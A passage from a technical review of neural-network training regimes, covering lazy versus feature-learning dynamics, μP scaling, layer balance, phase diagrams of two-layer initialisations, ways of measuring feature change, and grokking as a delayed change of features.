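| 1/2 (μP) | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100% |

The last column is N^(r − 1/2), which shrinks with width for every r below 1/2, though slowly if r is close to 1/2. With r = 1/4, the width must grow from ten thousand to a hundred million for the relative change to fall from 10% to 1%. At infinite width, training is lazy for every r below 1/2, but in a real network the transition is gradual.

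Karkada also shows that rescaling the weights gives exactly the same training with the learning rate kept at 1. This scales all the initial weights down by multiplying them by α, and scales each layer's fixed multiplier up by 1/α to compensate. The last layer's multiplier also absorbs the output scale, so it ends up unchanged. In this form, μP starts with weights √N times smaller than the NTK network's, in agreement with the main rule.

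Default initialisation in most software is not on this scale. It uses no multipliers and gives each weight a size of about 1/√(number of inputs). With a fixed learning rate, the outputs explode once the network is wide enough. If the learning rate shrinks fast enough with width, training is stable but a very wide network becomes lazy. Karkada saw the outputs explode in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a learning rate of 1. At moderate widths the same network trained stably, which suggested to him that ordinary networks may behave much like μP ones.

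Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which the best learning rate for a transformer fell as the model got wider under the default scheme, but stayed nearly constant under μP. With μP, an engineer can therefore tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

### Where the regimes meet

In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) measured the boundary directly. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 10,000 images of clothing sorted into two classes. Each network had the NTK factor 1/√N and a further output scale α, which they varied over eleven orders of magnitude. They subtracted the initial output and divided the loss by α².

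The regime depended on the width N and output scale α through the product α√N. Curves of test error for different widths coincided when plotted against α√N, as did curves of the relative change in the tangent kernel. This change scaled as 1/(α√N) in the lazy regime and roughly as (α√N)^−1.3 in the feature-learning regime. The crossover was at α ≈ 1/√N, where the kernel changed by about its own size. Combined with the factor of 1/√N already in the network, this gives a total output scale of 1/N, the mean-field value.

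Geiger and colleagues explain the boundary by comparing how fast the network fits the data with how fast its features change. Because the loss is divided by α², a lazy network fits the data in a time that doesn't depend on α or N. The inputs to the hidden units change at a rate of about 1/(α√N). If α√N is large, the network fits the data before the features have changed much. If it is small, the features change substantially at time α√N, before the network has fitted the data. By then the contributions of the hidden units have lined up and the unscaled output has grown by a factor of √N, but multiplied by α it is still too small, so the weights have to keep growing.

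At a fixed α, widening a network pushes it towards the lazy regime. For α = 0.1, α√N is 1 at a width of 100 and 10 at a width of 10,000. Karkada objects to experiments that vary the width this way because the richness changes too, from 1/2 for the first network to 1/4 for the second on his scale. He recommends choosing the richness r first and computing α from it. Geiger and colleagues also had trouble at the extremes that he rules out. When they did not subtract the initial output, training failed to converge for α much larger than 1, and when α√N was below 0.0001, the results varied enormously from one random start to the next.

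### Balance between layers

Two networks can have the same overall scale but divide it differently between the layers. For a single ReLU unit with hidden weights w and readout weight a, gradient flow with learning rates η_w and η_a leaves one quantity unchanged:

$$\delta = \eta_w\,a^2 - \eta_a\,\|w\|^2$$

This follows from multiplying each weight by its rate of change. For the readout weight, the product is a·σ(w·x) times the learning rate η_a and the error. For the hidden weights, it is a·σ′(w·x)(w·x) times η_w and the same error. A ReLU satisfies σ(z) = σ′(z)z, so the two products are equal once each is divided by its learning rate. A layer that starts with much larger weights than the other therefore keeps larger weights until the other layer's weights have grown to a comparable size.

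*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) classifies initialisations by the sign of δ. If δ is positive, the initialisation is called upstream, and the readout is heavy and the hidden weights learn faster. If δ is negative, the initialisation is called downstream, and the readout learns faster. If δ is zero, the layers are balanced.

They first solved a linear network with one hidden unit, f = a(w·x). With equal learning rates its tangent kernel is a²(x·x′) + (w·x)(w·x′).

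- In an upstream network the first term dominates. Training changes w but hardly a, so the kernel stays constant and the network is lazy.
- In a balanced network both terms change, and the network learns features.
- In a downstream network the readout quickly finds the best fit that the initial direction of w allows. If that direction is wrong, w then turns towards the right one, slowly. So training starts lazy and becomes rich after a delay that grows with |δ|.

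In wider linear networks, the effect of imbalance also depends on the network's shape. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as both the input and the output, a strong imbalance in either direction makes the network lazy. A narrower hidden layer can limit which solutions a lazy network can reach, and then imbalance in one of the two directions leads to delayed feature learning instead. Fast feature learning requires balance in all these networks.

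Nam and colleagues add that balanced linear networks train nonlinearly even when their weights are large, which seems to contradict the main rule. The two-weight model of the previous section was also balanced, but it was lazy only because it subtracted its initial output. Without that subtraction, training has to undo the initial output.

With ReLU units, upstream initialisation has the opposite effect. Suppose a unit has a readout weight of 1 and a hidden weight vector of length 0.01. Moving the hidden weights by 0.02 is enough to reverse their direction, which changes which inputs activate the unit. If the readout weight is 0.01 and the hidden vector has length 1, the hidden weights have to move about 100 times as far with a gradient 100 times smaller, so the unit turns about 10,000 times more slowly. In an upstream network with a small overall scale, the units turn towards useful directions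 before the network has fitted anything. The linear network doesn't benefit from this because it has no pattern of active and inactive units to change.

Kunin and colleagues tested this with a wide ReLU network trained to imitate a narrow one. At a small overall scale, the wide network's units lined up with those of the narrow network under an upstream initialisation but not under a downstream one. Training was lazy at a large overall scale, as usual. In the upstream networks, the activation patterns changed a great deal while the weights moved little, so the distance the weights move is a poor measure of feature learning here.

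Experiments on practical networks lowered the initial size of the first layer and, where there was no normalisation, raised the last layer's by the same factor. In image classifiers, this produced clearer edge detectors in the first layer. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, shrinking only the embedding, which held less than 6% of the parameters, made the network go from memorising to generalising considerably sooner. These results support the idea beyond two layers, but the theory doesn't extend to deep nonlinear networks, and the conservation law holds exactly only for gradient flow.

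### The scale of the data and the learning rate

Initial weights are large or small only relative to the task. Multiplying the output by α is equivalent to dividing the targets by α, so making the targets 100 times as large has the same effect on the regime as dividing α by 100. In the model of Nam and colleagues, the ratio S/ε² of the target to the initial product measures this relative scale. Larger inputs, by contrast, make a ReLU network without biases lazier, because multiplying every input by 100 multiplies the output by 100.

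A global learning rate changes only the speed of gradient flow. Learning rates that differ between layers also change its path, because δ depends on them. Karkada shows that giving one layer a learning rate 100 times as high is equivalent to making its weights 10 times smaller and multiplying them by a fixed factor of 10. Raising the first layer's learning rate is therefore another way to make an initialisation more upstream.

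With finite steps and noise, even the global learning rate affects whether a network stays lazy. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) analyses training in which random noise perturbs the targets at each step. The noise gradually shrinks the first layer's weights, which pushes the network out of the lazy regime. The number of steps needed is proportional to 1/(σ²η²), where σ is the noise level and η the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate cuts it to a quarter. Surprisingly, wider networks also leave the regime faster. This may be partly because the paper counts a unit as lazy only while its weights have moved by less than 1/√N.

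### A map of two-layer initialisations

Overall scale and layer balance together determine the regime of a very wide two-layer network. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, drew the map. Suppose that the hidden weights start with size W and the readout weights with size A, and write c for the whole factor in front of the sum. (Luo and colleagues write the factor as 1/α, so their α is the inverse of an output scale.) The two coordinates are

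$$\gamma = -\frac{\log(cAW)}{\log N}, \qquad \gamma' = -\frac{\log(A/W)}{\log N}$$

in the limit of large N. A larger γ means a smaller overall scale, and a larger γ′ means a readout that is smaller relative to the hidden layer. Luo and colleagues distinguish three regimes by the relative change in the hidden weights during training. It tends to zero in the linear regime, stays of order one in the critical regime and tends to infinity in the condensed regime, where the active units gather in a few directions.

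The conservation law gives a rough boundary for lazy training if we ignore the input dimension and assume equal learning rates. To produce an output of size 1, the units need a combined scale N·c·A·W of about 1. If this scale is already much larger than 1, tiny weight changes suffice and the network is lazy. If it is much smaller, some weights have to grow. If only the readout grew, it would have to reach a size of 1/(N·c·W). By the conservation law, the squared hidden weights grow by about as much as the squared readout weights. This growth is negligible if 1/(N·c·W) is much smaller than W, or equivalently if N·c·W² is much larger than 1.

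A wide two-layer network is lazy if either N·c·A·W or N·c·W² is large. In Luo and colleagues' coordinates, this means γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1. The second condition covers networks with a small readout, which are lazy however small the readout gets. There is no matching condition on N·c·A², so a large readout alone can't make the network lazy if the overall scale is small.

Luo and colleagues place the common initialisation schemes on the map. The regimes in the last column follow from the boundary above.

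| Scheme | Factor c | Hidden weights W | Readout weights A | (γ, γ′) | Regime at infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1 | √(1/d) | √(1/N) | (1/2, 1/2) | lazy |
| He | 1 | √(2/d) | √(2/N) | (1/2, 1/2) | lazy |
| NTK | 1/√N | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 0) | lazy |
| Xavier | 1 | √(2/(N + d)) | √(2/(N + 1)) | (1, 0) | on the boundary |
| Mean-field | 1/N | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | on the boundary |

Xavier initialisation falls in the same category as the mean-field network because its hidden weights, like its output weights, shrink as the hidden width N grows. It differs noticeably from LeCun's scheme only when the hidden layer is much wider than the input. With 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the combined scale N·c·A·W is 1.5 for Xavier and 1.1 for LeCun. With a million hidden units, it is only 2 for Xavier but 36 for LeCun.

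Luo and colleagues illustrated the regimes by training 1,000 ReLU units on four data points with one-dimensional inputs, setting A = W = 1. With a factor of 1/√N (γ = 1/2), the units stayed where they were and the fitted curve was rather jagged. With a factor of 1/N, the curve was smooth. With N^−1.75, or about 1/178,000, the active units gathered in a few directions and the network joined the points with straight lines.

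*Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) reaches a similar boundary by starting from the spectrum of a network's hidden representation. Up to a constant, the network is lazy when its feature-learning strength is far below W√(2W² + A²), which is roughly W times the larger of W and A, as in the two conditions above. Networks with the same total scale can have very different thresholds. The threshold is 1 when W = 0.1 and A = 10, but 141 when W = 10 and A = 0.1, so the network with the larger hidden-layer scale needs far more feature-learning strength to leave the lazy regime.

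Maps of this kind show which regime a network starts in under plain gradient flow, but the network can change regime during training. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) analyses a model with very large initial weights of size s and a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The model is lazy at first and turns rich at a time of about 2 log(s)/λ. With λ = 0.01, this time is 921 for s = 100 and 1,842 for s = 10,000, so making the initial weights a hundred times larger only doubles it.

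## What training does to the random features

Training can preserve a network's random features in several senses. The weights can stay close to their starting values. Each hidden unit can keep computing the same function of the input. Or the features can change but keep their information, so that a readout trained later can still compute anything from the hidden layer that it could have computed at the start.

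The weights, the features, and what a readout can recover from the features can each change without a matching change in the others. As in the upstream networks of the previous section, a ReLU unit with tiny hidden weights can reverse its feature while the weights hardly move. If the corner pixels of the images are always black, weight decay (a penalty that shrinks all weights) can shrink the weights attached to those pixels to almost zero without changing any activation. And if two units that compute u and v at the start later compute u + v and u − v, both features have changed, but a readout can still recover u and v by adding and subtracting.

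Freezing the hidden layer preserves the weights, the features and the information exactly. Lazy training preserves all three to leading order, and the approximation improves as the output scale α grows. Rich training changes both the weights and the features, and how much of the information survives depends on how much training overwrites them.

Neither freezing nor lazy training selects the useful features. In an input space with 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random weight vector and any given direction typically has a magnitude of about 0.03. If the target depends only on that direction, both methods leave practically every unit with this poor overlap, and the network has to fit the target by combining these units.

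### Measuring the change

Weight displacement is the length of the change in the weights divided by their initial length. For ReLU networks, one can also count how often a unit is in the same on/off state for the same input before and after training. A third measure is the relative change in the tangent kernel. The fourth, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two kernel matrices K and L computed on the same inputs:

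$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\langle K_c,L_c\rangle}{\|K_c\|\,\|L_c\|}$$

The subscript c means that we first subtract the average feature vector, and ⟨K_c, L_c⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. For the feature kernels before and after training, a CKA of 1 means that the centered similarities between all pairs of inputs are unchanged up to an overall factor.

These measures can disagree badly. Suppose a very wide ReLU layer has hidden weight vectors of length 1 in random directions, fixed readout weights of +1 or −1, and two-dimensional inputs spread evenly around a circle. We can work out what each measure gives for three drastic changes to the hidden layer:

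| Change to the hidden layer | Weight displacement | Same on/off state | Change in tangent kernel | CKA of the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every weight | 100% | 100% | 117% | 1 |
| Redraw every unit at random | 141% | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| Turn every unit to the nearer of two opposite directions | 85% | 75% | 54% | 0.71 |

Doubling the weights is harmless because a readout can halve its own weights to compensate, but it causes the largest change in the tangent kernel. Redrawing the units destroys every individual feature, but neither kernel measure detects this, because the kernel of a very wide layer, and therefore the predictions, don't depend on the random draw. The last change moves the weights least, but it is the only one that loses information. It leaves the layer responding to only one of the two input coordinates, and no readout can recover the other.

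CKA between the kernels before and after training can be too coarse to detect feature learning. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) reports that it stayed nearly flat across all the output scales and training-set sizes tested, even where the networks were learning features. The paper attributes this to CKA counting all eigenspaces of the kernel equally, while the learning took place in only a few. The raw change in the kernel was too sensitive, and mostly tracked how far the weights had moved. The final kernel's alignment with the target function gave a clear signal.

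CKA can also measure how well features align with the labels if the second matrix is yyᵀ, which is built from the labels. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) found that tangent features became more aligned with class labels during training on handwritten digits and small photographs, and interpreted this as a form of feature selection.

Measures of how much features change don't capture how good the initial features were. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* shows this in 300-unit recurrent networks trained on neuroscience tasks. It measures manifold capacity, which is high when the classes remain separable after projecting the activations to few dimensions. Networks that started with low-rank weight matrices changed more than those that started with high-rank ones, but both ended at about the same capacity. The high-rank networks were lazier because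 their initial features already separated the classes better.

Units' on/off states can also settle before the weights do. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues prove in *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) that, for almost all weights and inputs, a small enough change in the weights leaves every unit's on/off state unchanged. They also tracked on/off states and weights during training in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. Changes in the on/off states died down about three times earlier than the weight updates. Late in training, weight displacement can therefore keep growing while the units respond to the same inputs as before.

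### One gradient step

Training can also add something to the random features without replacing them. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) worked out what a single gradient step adds. They studied a two-layer network with standard Gaussian inputs in the limit where the number of examples n, the input dimension d and the width N all grow in proportion. The hidden weight vectors start with length about 1, the readout weights are about 1/√N, and the sum over neurons is multiplied by a further 1/√N, so the initial output is close to zero. The step changes only the hidden weights.

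Since the output is near zero, each example's error is essentially its label. The gradient for unit j therefore adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, by the slope of the activation function at that input, and by the readout weight a_j. The slope differs from input to input, but Ba and colleagues prove that replacing it by its average, μ₁, barely affects the gradient matrix. The step is then

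$$w_j \;\to\; w_j + \eta\,\mu_1\,a_j\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,x_i\right)$$

The vector in brackets is the same for every unit. All the units move along one line, and only the distance, which is proportional to a_j, differs between them. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector has rank one, so the new weight matrix is the old random one plus a rank-one term. With enough data, the shared vector points along the linear part of the target, that is, the direction of the best linear fit. (For the XOR points of the first section the vector is exactly zero, because the labelled inputs cancel. The result needs a target with some linear part.)

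The singular values of a large random matrix fill a continuous band, called the bulk. The rank-one term can push a single singular value, called a spike, out of the bulk, while in the limit all the others stay where they were. Whether a spike appears depends on θ = η μ₁ μ₁*, where μ₁* is the size of the target's linear part. With unlimited data and N = d, a spike appears only if θ exceeds 1. The squared cosine between the spike's direction and the target's is then 1 − 1/θ², which is 0.56 for θ = 1.5 and 0.96 for θ = 5. With less data, the spike is less aligned with the target.

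Ba and colleagues compare a learning rate that stays constant as the width N grows with one that grows like √N, as it does under μP. With the constant rate, each unit's weight vector moves only about 1/√N of its length, which is 1% for N = 10,000. But the vectors all move along the same line, so together their movements match the largest singular value of the random weight matrix in size. With the √N rate, each weight vector moves by about its own length.

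To measure the gain from either step, they froze the new hidden layer and fitted a readout to fresh examples by ridge regression. They compared its error with that of the best linear function of the input. In this limit, neither the initial random features nor the initial tangent kernel can beat that function, nor can any kernel that depends only on the inputs' distances or inner products. For example, if the target is a ReLU of one coordinate, the best linear function leaves 27% of the target's variance unexplained.

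With the constant learning rate, the updated features always have a lower test error than the initial ones, provided that the activation function and the target both have a linear part. But they can't beat the best linear function, and the gain disappears when the network is much wider than the input dimension. With the larger learning rate, the updated features can beat the best linear function on some targets. If the target and the activation function are both the S-shaped error function, the test error falls towards zero in proportion to d/n. If both are tanh, the test error drops below that of the best linear function. For other pairs, one step may not be enough.

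These theorems assume an idealised procedure in which the readout stays fixed during the step and the later regression uses new data. They still show that a network can gain a useful feature while nearly all the randomness in its weight matrix remains.

### The spectrum after longer training

Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained both layers to convergence. They used a network of 1,500 tanh units, with 2,000 examples of 1,000-dimensional inputs, and gave it the same initial weights every time. The table compares four training runs with the linearised model:

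| Training method | Learning rate | Spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all the data | 5.0 | unchanged | 0.364 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | unchanged | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | bulk plus a spike | 0.238 |
| Adam (adapts the step size for each weight) | 0.092 | heavy tail | 0.211 |
| Linearised model | – | – | 0.319 |

The spike therefore survives ordinary training to convergence, and again it appears only above a threshold learning rate. In the run with a spike, the leading direction of the weight matrix lined up with the direction in the target. The two networks whose spectra didn't change did slightly worse than the linearised model. For gradient descent on the hidden layer alone, with a small enough learning rate and a wide enough network, Wang and colleagues prove that the bulk stays the same throughout training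 and that the weights' total movement is negligible compared with their initial size. (The second part matters, because redrawing all the weights would also leave the bulk unchanged.)

A heavy tail means that many singular values, not just one, have moved out of the band. This helps when the target has several directions to learn. With a target built from five directions, the 100 leading directions of the Adam-trained weights captured those five much better than the 100 leading directions of weights trained by the other methods. But another network ended up with heavy-tailed weights and predicted worse than a constant would have, so a heavy tail alone does not guarantee good predictions.

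Training can also discard the random weights but keep some of their randomness. Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, analyse a target that depends on only r directions of the input. They remove the target's mean and linear part before training, then use weight decay strong enough to cancel the initial weights in the first step. Each unit's new weight vector is approximately a matrix H applied to its initial direction, multiplied by a factor that depends on its readout weight. H maps every vector into the r-dimensional subspace that the target depends on. If r is 3 and the input has 1,000 dimensions, each unit keeps only three random coordinates out of 1,000.

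Zhou and Ge describe networks at this point as doing random features within the target subspace. If the hidden layer then stays fixed, reaching an error of ε takes about (1/ε)^O(r) units. This number depends on r and not on the full input dimension, but it grows quickly as ε shrinks. Training the hidden layer further can align the units with the exact directions, as the next section describes.

### Units that turn before they grow

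With very small initial weights, training overwrites the random features almost entirely. At first the output is almost zero, so each error nearly equals the label and the units move almost independently. Suppose the two layers are balanced, meaning that each ReLU unit's readout weight has the same magnitude as its hidden weight vector. Let p be the sum of y_i x_i over the inputs that activate the unit. Under gradient flow, the hidden weight vector turns towards p if the readout weight is positive and away from p if it is negative. The speed of turning doesn't depend on the vector's length, but the length grows at a rate proportional to itself. A very short vector therefore has time to turn before it becomes long enough for the unit to affect the output.

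On the XOR points, a unit with a positive readout weight that starts out pointing along (1, 0) is active on (1, 1), which has label +1, and on (1, −1), which has label −1. So p = (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), and the unit turns upwards. If it went past (1, 1), it would switch off for (1, −1) and on for (−1, 1), and p would become (2, 0) and turn it back. The unit therefore settles in the direction of (1, 1). The turn takes 0.44 units of time, during which the unit's length grows by only 41%. If it started with a length of 0.001, it would then need about 4.6 more units of time to reach a length of 1 at its current rate of growth.

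Each of the remaining units does the same with one of the four points. Units with positive readout weights turn to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and those with negative weights turn to (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Gradient descent arrives at the four-unit solution from the first section, however many units there are. A unit's random start affects only which of the four directions it takes and how large it becomes.

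This early alignment occurs in two-layer ReLU networks more generally. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) describes the units as turning towards critical directions of a function that depends only on the data. Typical learning problems have only a few such directions, so the units cover all directions at the start but only a few by the end of this phase. In an example from *Compressive Sensing* (2026), the units point in three directions after 3,000 iterations.

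*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) follows 50 units trained on two-dimensional data. Each unit either aligned with one of two directions set by the data or died, meaning that no training input activated it any more. A dead unit gets no gradient, so its weights stop changing. After the alignment, the remaining units grew, the loss fell in two sharp drops, and the hidden weight matrix ended up approximately low-rank. *Compressive Sensing* notes that extending these results to deeper networks is still largely an open problem.

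The tangent kernel can go through a similar sequence, which Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) call silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. With small initial weights, the kernel's eigenvectors and relative eigenvalues change while the kernel is still tiny and the loss has hardly moved. Afterwards, only its overall scale grows. The trained network therefore computes the same function as kernel regression with its *final* tangent kernel. Like a lazy network, it is a kernel method, but its kernel depends on the data as well as on the random initialization. Atanasov and colleagues derived this for linear networks and observed it in others, using whitened data (inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance). Without whitening, the effect is weaker.

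### Why the random start stops mattering

Early alignment explains how a two-layer ReLU network forgets its initial directions. van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the architecture. They consider two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with targets y₁ and y₂, and ask how far apart their hidden representations end up. They treat everything below the hidden layer as one smooth function and everything above it as another, approximate both as linear between the two points, and apply gradient descent directly to these linear maps. If the two maps learn equally fast, the squared distance between the final representations is

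$$\frac{R}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{4}+S^2},\qquad R=(g^2-k^2)\,\|x_2-x_1\|^2,\quad S=\|x_2-x_1\|\,\|y_2-y_1\|$$

Here g is the factor by which the initial lower layers stretch the difference between the inputs, and k is the factor by which the initial upper layers stretch the difference between the representations. R therefore depends on the random initial weights, while S depends only on the data. If R is large and positive, the squared distance is about R, so the initial weights largely determine it. As the initial weights shrink, R goes to zero and the squared distance approaches S.

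Van Rossem and Saxe illustrate how the randomness disappears by assuming that g² and k² each have a mean and standard deviation of G. R then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1.4G. If the inputs and the targets are both a distance of 1 apart, S = 1. With G = 10, values of R one standard deviation below and above zero then give squared distances of 0.07 and 14. With G = 0.01, they give 0.993 and 1.007, so nearly every random start leads to almost the same distance.

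The formula also predicts that the representations of inputs with the same target merge when the initial weights are small, because S is then zero. Small weights make the representations start close together, and the smooth layers above can't easily treat them differently. If one representation already gives the right output, moving the other towards it reduces the loss. When the initial weights are large, the representations start far apart, and the upper layers can fit each one where it is.

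In experiments, a 20-layer network trained on XOR with small initial weights merged the pairs of points with equal labels, as predicted, but kept them apart when the initial weights were larger. A two-layer network merged only one pair, so the theory seems to hold only for flexible networks. In another task, a network saw images of blobs and had to report either the horizontal or the vertical position, depending on a context signal. Differences in the irrelevant position collapsed in the hidden layer when the initial weights were small but remained when they were large.

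On handwritten digits, the predicted and measured distances between representations had a correlation of 0.70. The theory describes only pairs of points, and van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend it to large datasets. The theory also fails at very large initial weights, where the representations start too far apart for the linear approximation to hold.

### What remains of the irrelevant inputs

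The continuous XOR task from the first section shows how the hidden layers differ when part of the input is irrelevant. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, each input is a pair of angles, given to the network as their cosines and sines, so the inputs lie on a torus in four dimensions. The network has to determine whether exactly one of the two angles lies in the first half of its circle, which depends only on the sines.

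The rich networks, with 100 hidden units, therefore dropped the cosines, while the lazy ones kept all four inputs. A network of only four units also dropped the cosines. The paper measures this difference with the participation ratio, which roughly counts the dimensions that a representation uses. It is 4 if four directions carry equal weight and close to 1 if one dominates. Over training, the rich networks developed low-dimensional representations, while the lazy ones stayed high-dimensional, at a level set by the initialisation.

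The paper also solves a linear network exactly on the simpler AND task. The hidden weights in this network have a part along the useful input direction and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has zero gradient, so it keeps its random values throughout training. Training therefore leaves the irrelevant features in place but makes the useful one so large that they hardly matter by comparison. If the initial weights are about 0.01 and the learned ones about 1, the irrelevant part contributes roughly one part in 10,000 to the feature kernel. A later readout could in principle still recover it, but only with very large weights, and a little noise or a ridge penalty would prevent this. Weight decay would remove the irrelevant part altogether.

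Training a new readout on a different task tests more directly what remains. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear classifier on their last hidden layer to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the new classes improved as the feature-learning strength increased to about 0.1, so the features that lazy training preserved were not the best ones for the new task. At a strength of around 1, accuracy on the new classes dropped sharply, although accuracy on the original ten did not.

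## Networks that start lazy and change their features later

Chizat and colleagues note that every smooth network behaves like its linearised model at the start of training, because its weights haven't moved far. Training counts as lazy only if the network stays close to its linearised model until training stops, so a network that is lazy in a short run may not be lazy in a longer one.

The guarantees weaken with time too. Under the squared-error bound given earlier, training for ten times as many steps requires an output scale 100 times as large to keep the same guarantee. The bounds that hold for all time require a strongly convex loss, and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, isn't strongly convex. It keeps falling as the network assigns higher probability to the right answers, so the weights never settle.

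Early in training, even a fairly narrow network can behave almost like a linear function of its input. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved this in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* for two-layer networks whose width and number of training examples only slightly exceed the input dimension d. If only the hidden weights train, the network makes nearly the same predictions as a linear function for about (d log d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. This holds both on the training data and on new data from the same distribution. If the inputs vary by similar amounts in every direction, the linear function has almost reached its best fit by then. The theorem doesn't cover later training, when the network may leave the lazy regime.

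### A few units take over

In *The Quenching-Activation Behavior of the Gradient Descent Dynamics*, Ma, Wu and E (2020) followed two-layer ReLU networks past this point. Their initialisation resembled Xavier's, with hidden weight vectors of length about 1 and much smaller readout weights. In most runs they set the readout weights to exactly zero, which made little difference. Because the readout weights are so small, the hidden weights barely move at first, and the network starts out as a random-feature model.

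In one experiment, a network of 200 units learned to imitate a single ReLU unit from effectively unlimited data. Its loss followed that of the random-feature model until the random-feature model stopped improving. The network's loss kept falling, and in the end only two of its units contributed significantly to the output.

The random-feature phase determines which units these are. The best readout for the frozen features has a few large weights, and each hidden unit's gradient is proportional to its readout weight, so the units with large readout weights start to turn. As these units take over the task, the other units' readout weights shrink, which slows their hidden weights even more. Ma and colleagues call the few dominant units activated and the rest quenched. A quenched unit stays near its random start but hardly affects the output.

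Quenched units can activate later. When the target was an average of ReLU units pointing in all directions around a circle, the loss stayed almost flat for long periods, then dropped quickly as one or two more units activated. The split into active and quenched units depends on the target. When the target was built from 40 units, about 40 of the network's units ended up active. When the target spread its weight over directions in a 50-dimensional space, all the units changed smoothly and no small group dominated.

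With limited data, the outcome depended on the number of units N relative to the number of examples n:

| Units N | Examples n | Input dimension d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 200 | 20 | leaves the random-feature path, few units dominate |
| 30 | 200 | 19 | leaves the path, test error improves substantially |
| 150 | 200 | 19 | leaves the path, but test error soon levels off |
| 2,000 | 200 | 20 | stays on the path, test error levels off early |

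A likely reason is that N readout weights can usually fit about N examples exactly. With 2,000 units, the readout can remove all the error before the hidden weights have moved much, whereas with 30 units some error remains and keeps changing the hidden weights. Ma and colleagues classified the runs by eye, and the boundary between the two kinds of behaviour was fuzzy. Their networks were small and their targets artificial. In networks with the mean-field factor 1/N, by contrast, almost all the units moved and contributed.

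### Grokking as a delayed change of features

Sometimes a network fits its training data perfectly long before it does well on new data, which is called grokking. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) give a typical example in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. They trained a two-layer ReLU network to add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 97, using 40% of all possible pairs. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed close to chance. Accuracy on those pairs jumped to 100% only after roughly ten times as many steps.

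Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the network first fits the data with its initial features and only later learns better ones. They demonstrate this in a two-layer network with every readout weight fixed at 1:

$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi(w_j\cdot x),\qquad \phi(h)=h+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}h^2,\qquad y(x)=\frac{1}{2}(\beta\cdot x)^2$$

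The target y depends on a single direction β and has no linear part. The activation function φ is mostly linear when ε is small, so ε controls how well the initial tangent kernel suits the target. The kernel's eigenvalue is 1/d for linear functions and 2ε²/d² for the part of the target that singles out β. With d = 100 and ε = 1, a lazy network would learn linear functions 50 times as fast as that part of the target.

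A kernel method needs on the order of d² examples to learn this target, while a network that learns features needs on the order of d. Between these two sample sizes, the network can generalise only if it changes its features.

Kumar and colleagues trained the network by plain gradient descent, without weight decay. At first the training loss fell while the test loss rose, because the network was fitting the examples with a linear function of the input. After one or two thousand passes through the data, the weights began to line up with β and the test loss fell.

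Three things controlled the delay:

- **Output scale.** A larger α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. As α grows without limit, the network becomes kernel regression with the initial kernel and never generalises well. Larger initial weights had the same effect as a larger α.
- **Match between kernel and target.** A smaller ε lengthened the delay but led to a *lower* final test loss, because the network had to learn better features. In another experiment, the labels were eigenvectors of the initial kernel matrix. With the top eigenvector, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised.
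- **Amount of data.** With 50 examples the network didn't generalise, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the delay disappeared.

Other changes also help. Adding a small component of the solution to the initial weights removed the early rise in test loss. Nam and colleagues suggest larger targets, which reduce the relative size of the initial weights. Tian (2025) started the readout at zero in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, so that the first gradients reaching the hidden layer carried information about the labels instead of random noise. In deeper networks with little data, this shortened training from 1,000 passes to 100 in the best case.

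### How weight decay ends the lazy phase

Lyu and colleagues prove that a lazy phase can end abruptly. Their theorem assumes that the network has a smooth activation function and no bias terms, starts with an output of zero and weights of a large size s, and is trained with weight decay of a small strength λ. (They call the initial size α, but it multiplies the weights, not the output.)

Weight decay shrinks the weights to about s·e^(−λt) at time t, while their direction hardly changes. With L layers, the output scale is then s^L·e^(−Lλt). While this is large, tiny changes of direction are enough to fit the data, and the network makes the same predictions as a kernel method. The hidden units keep their random features apart from a common factor. The scale reaches 1 at about

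$$t=\frac{\log s}{\lambda}$$

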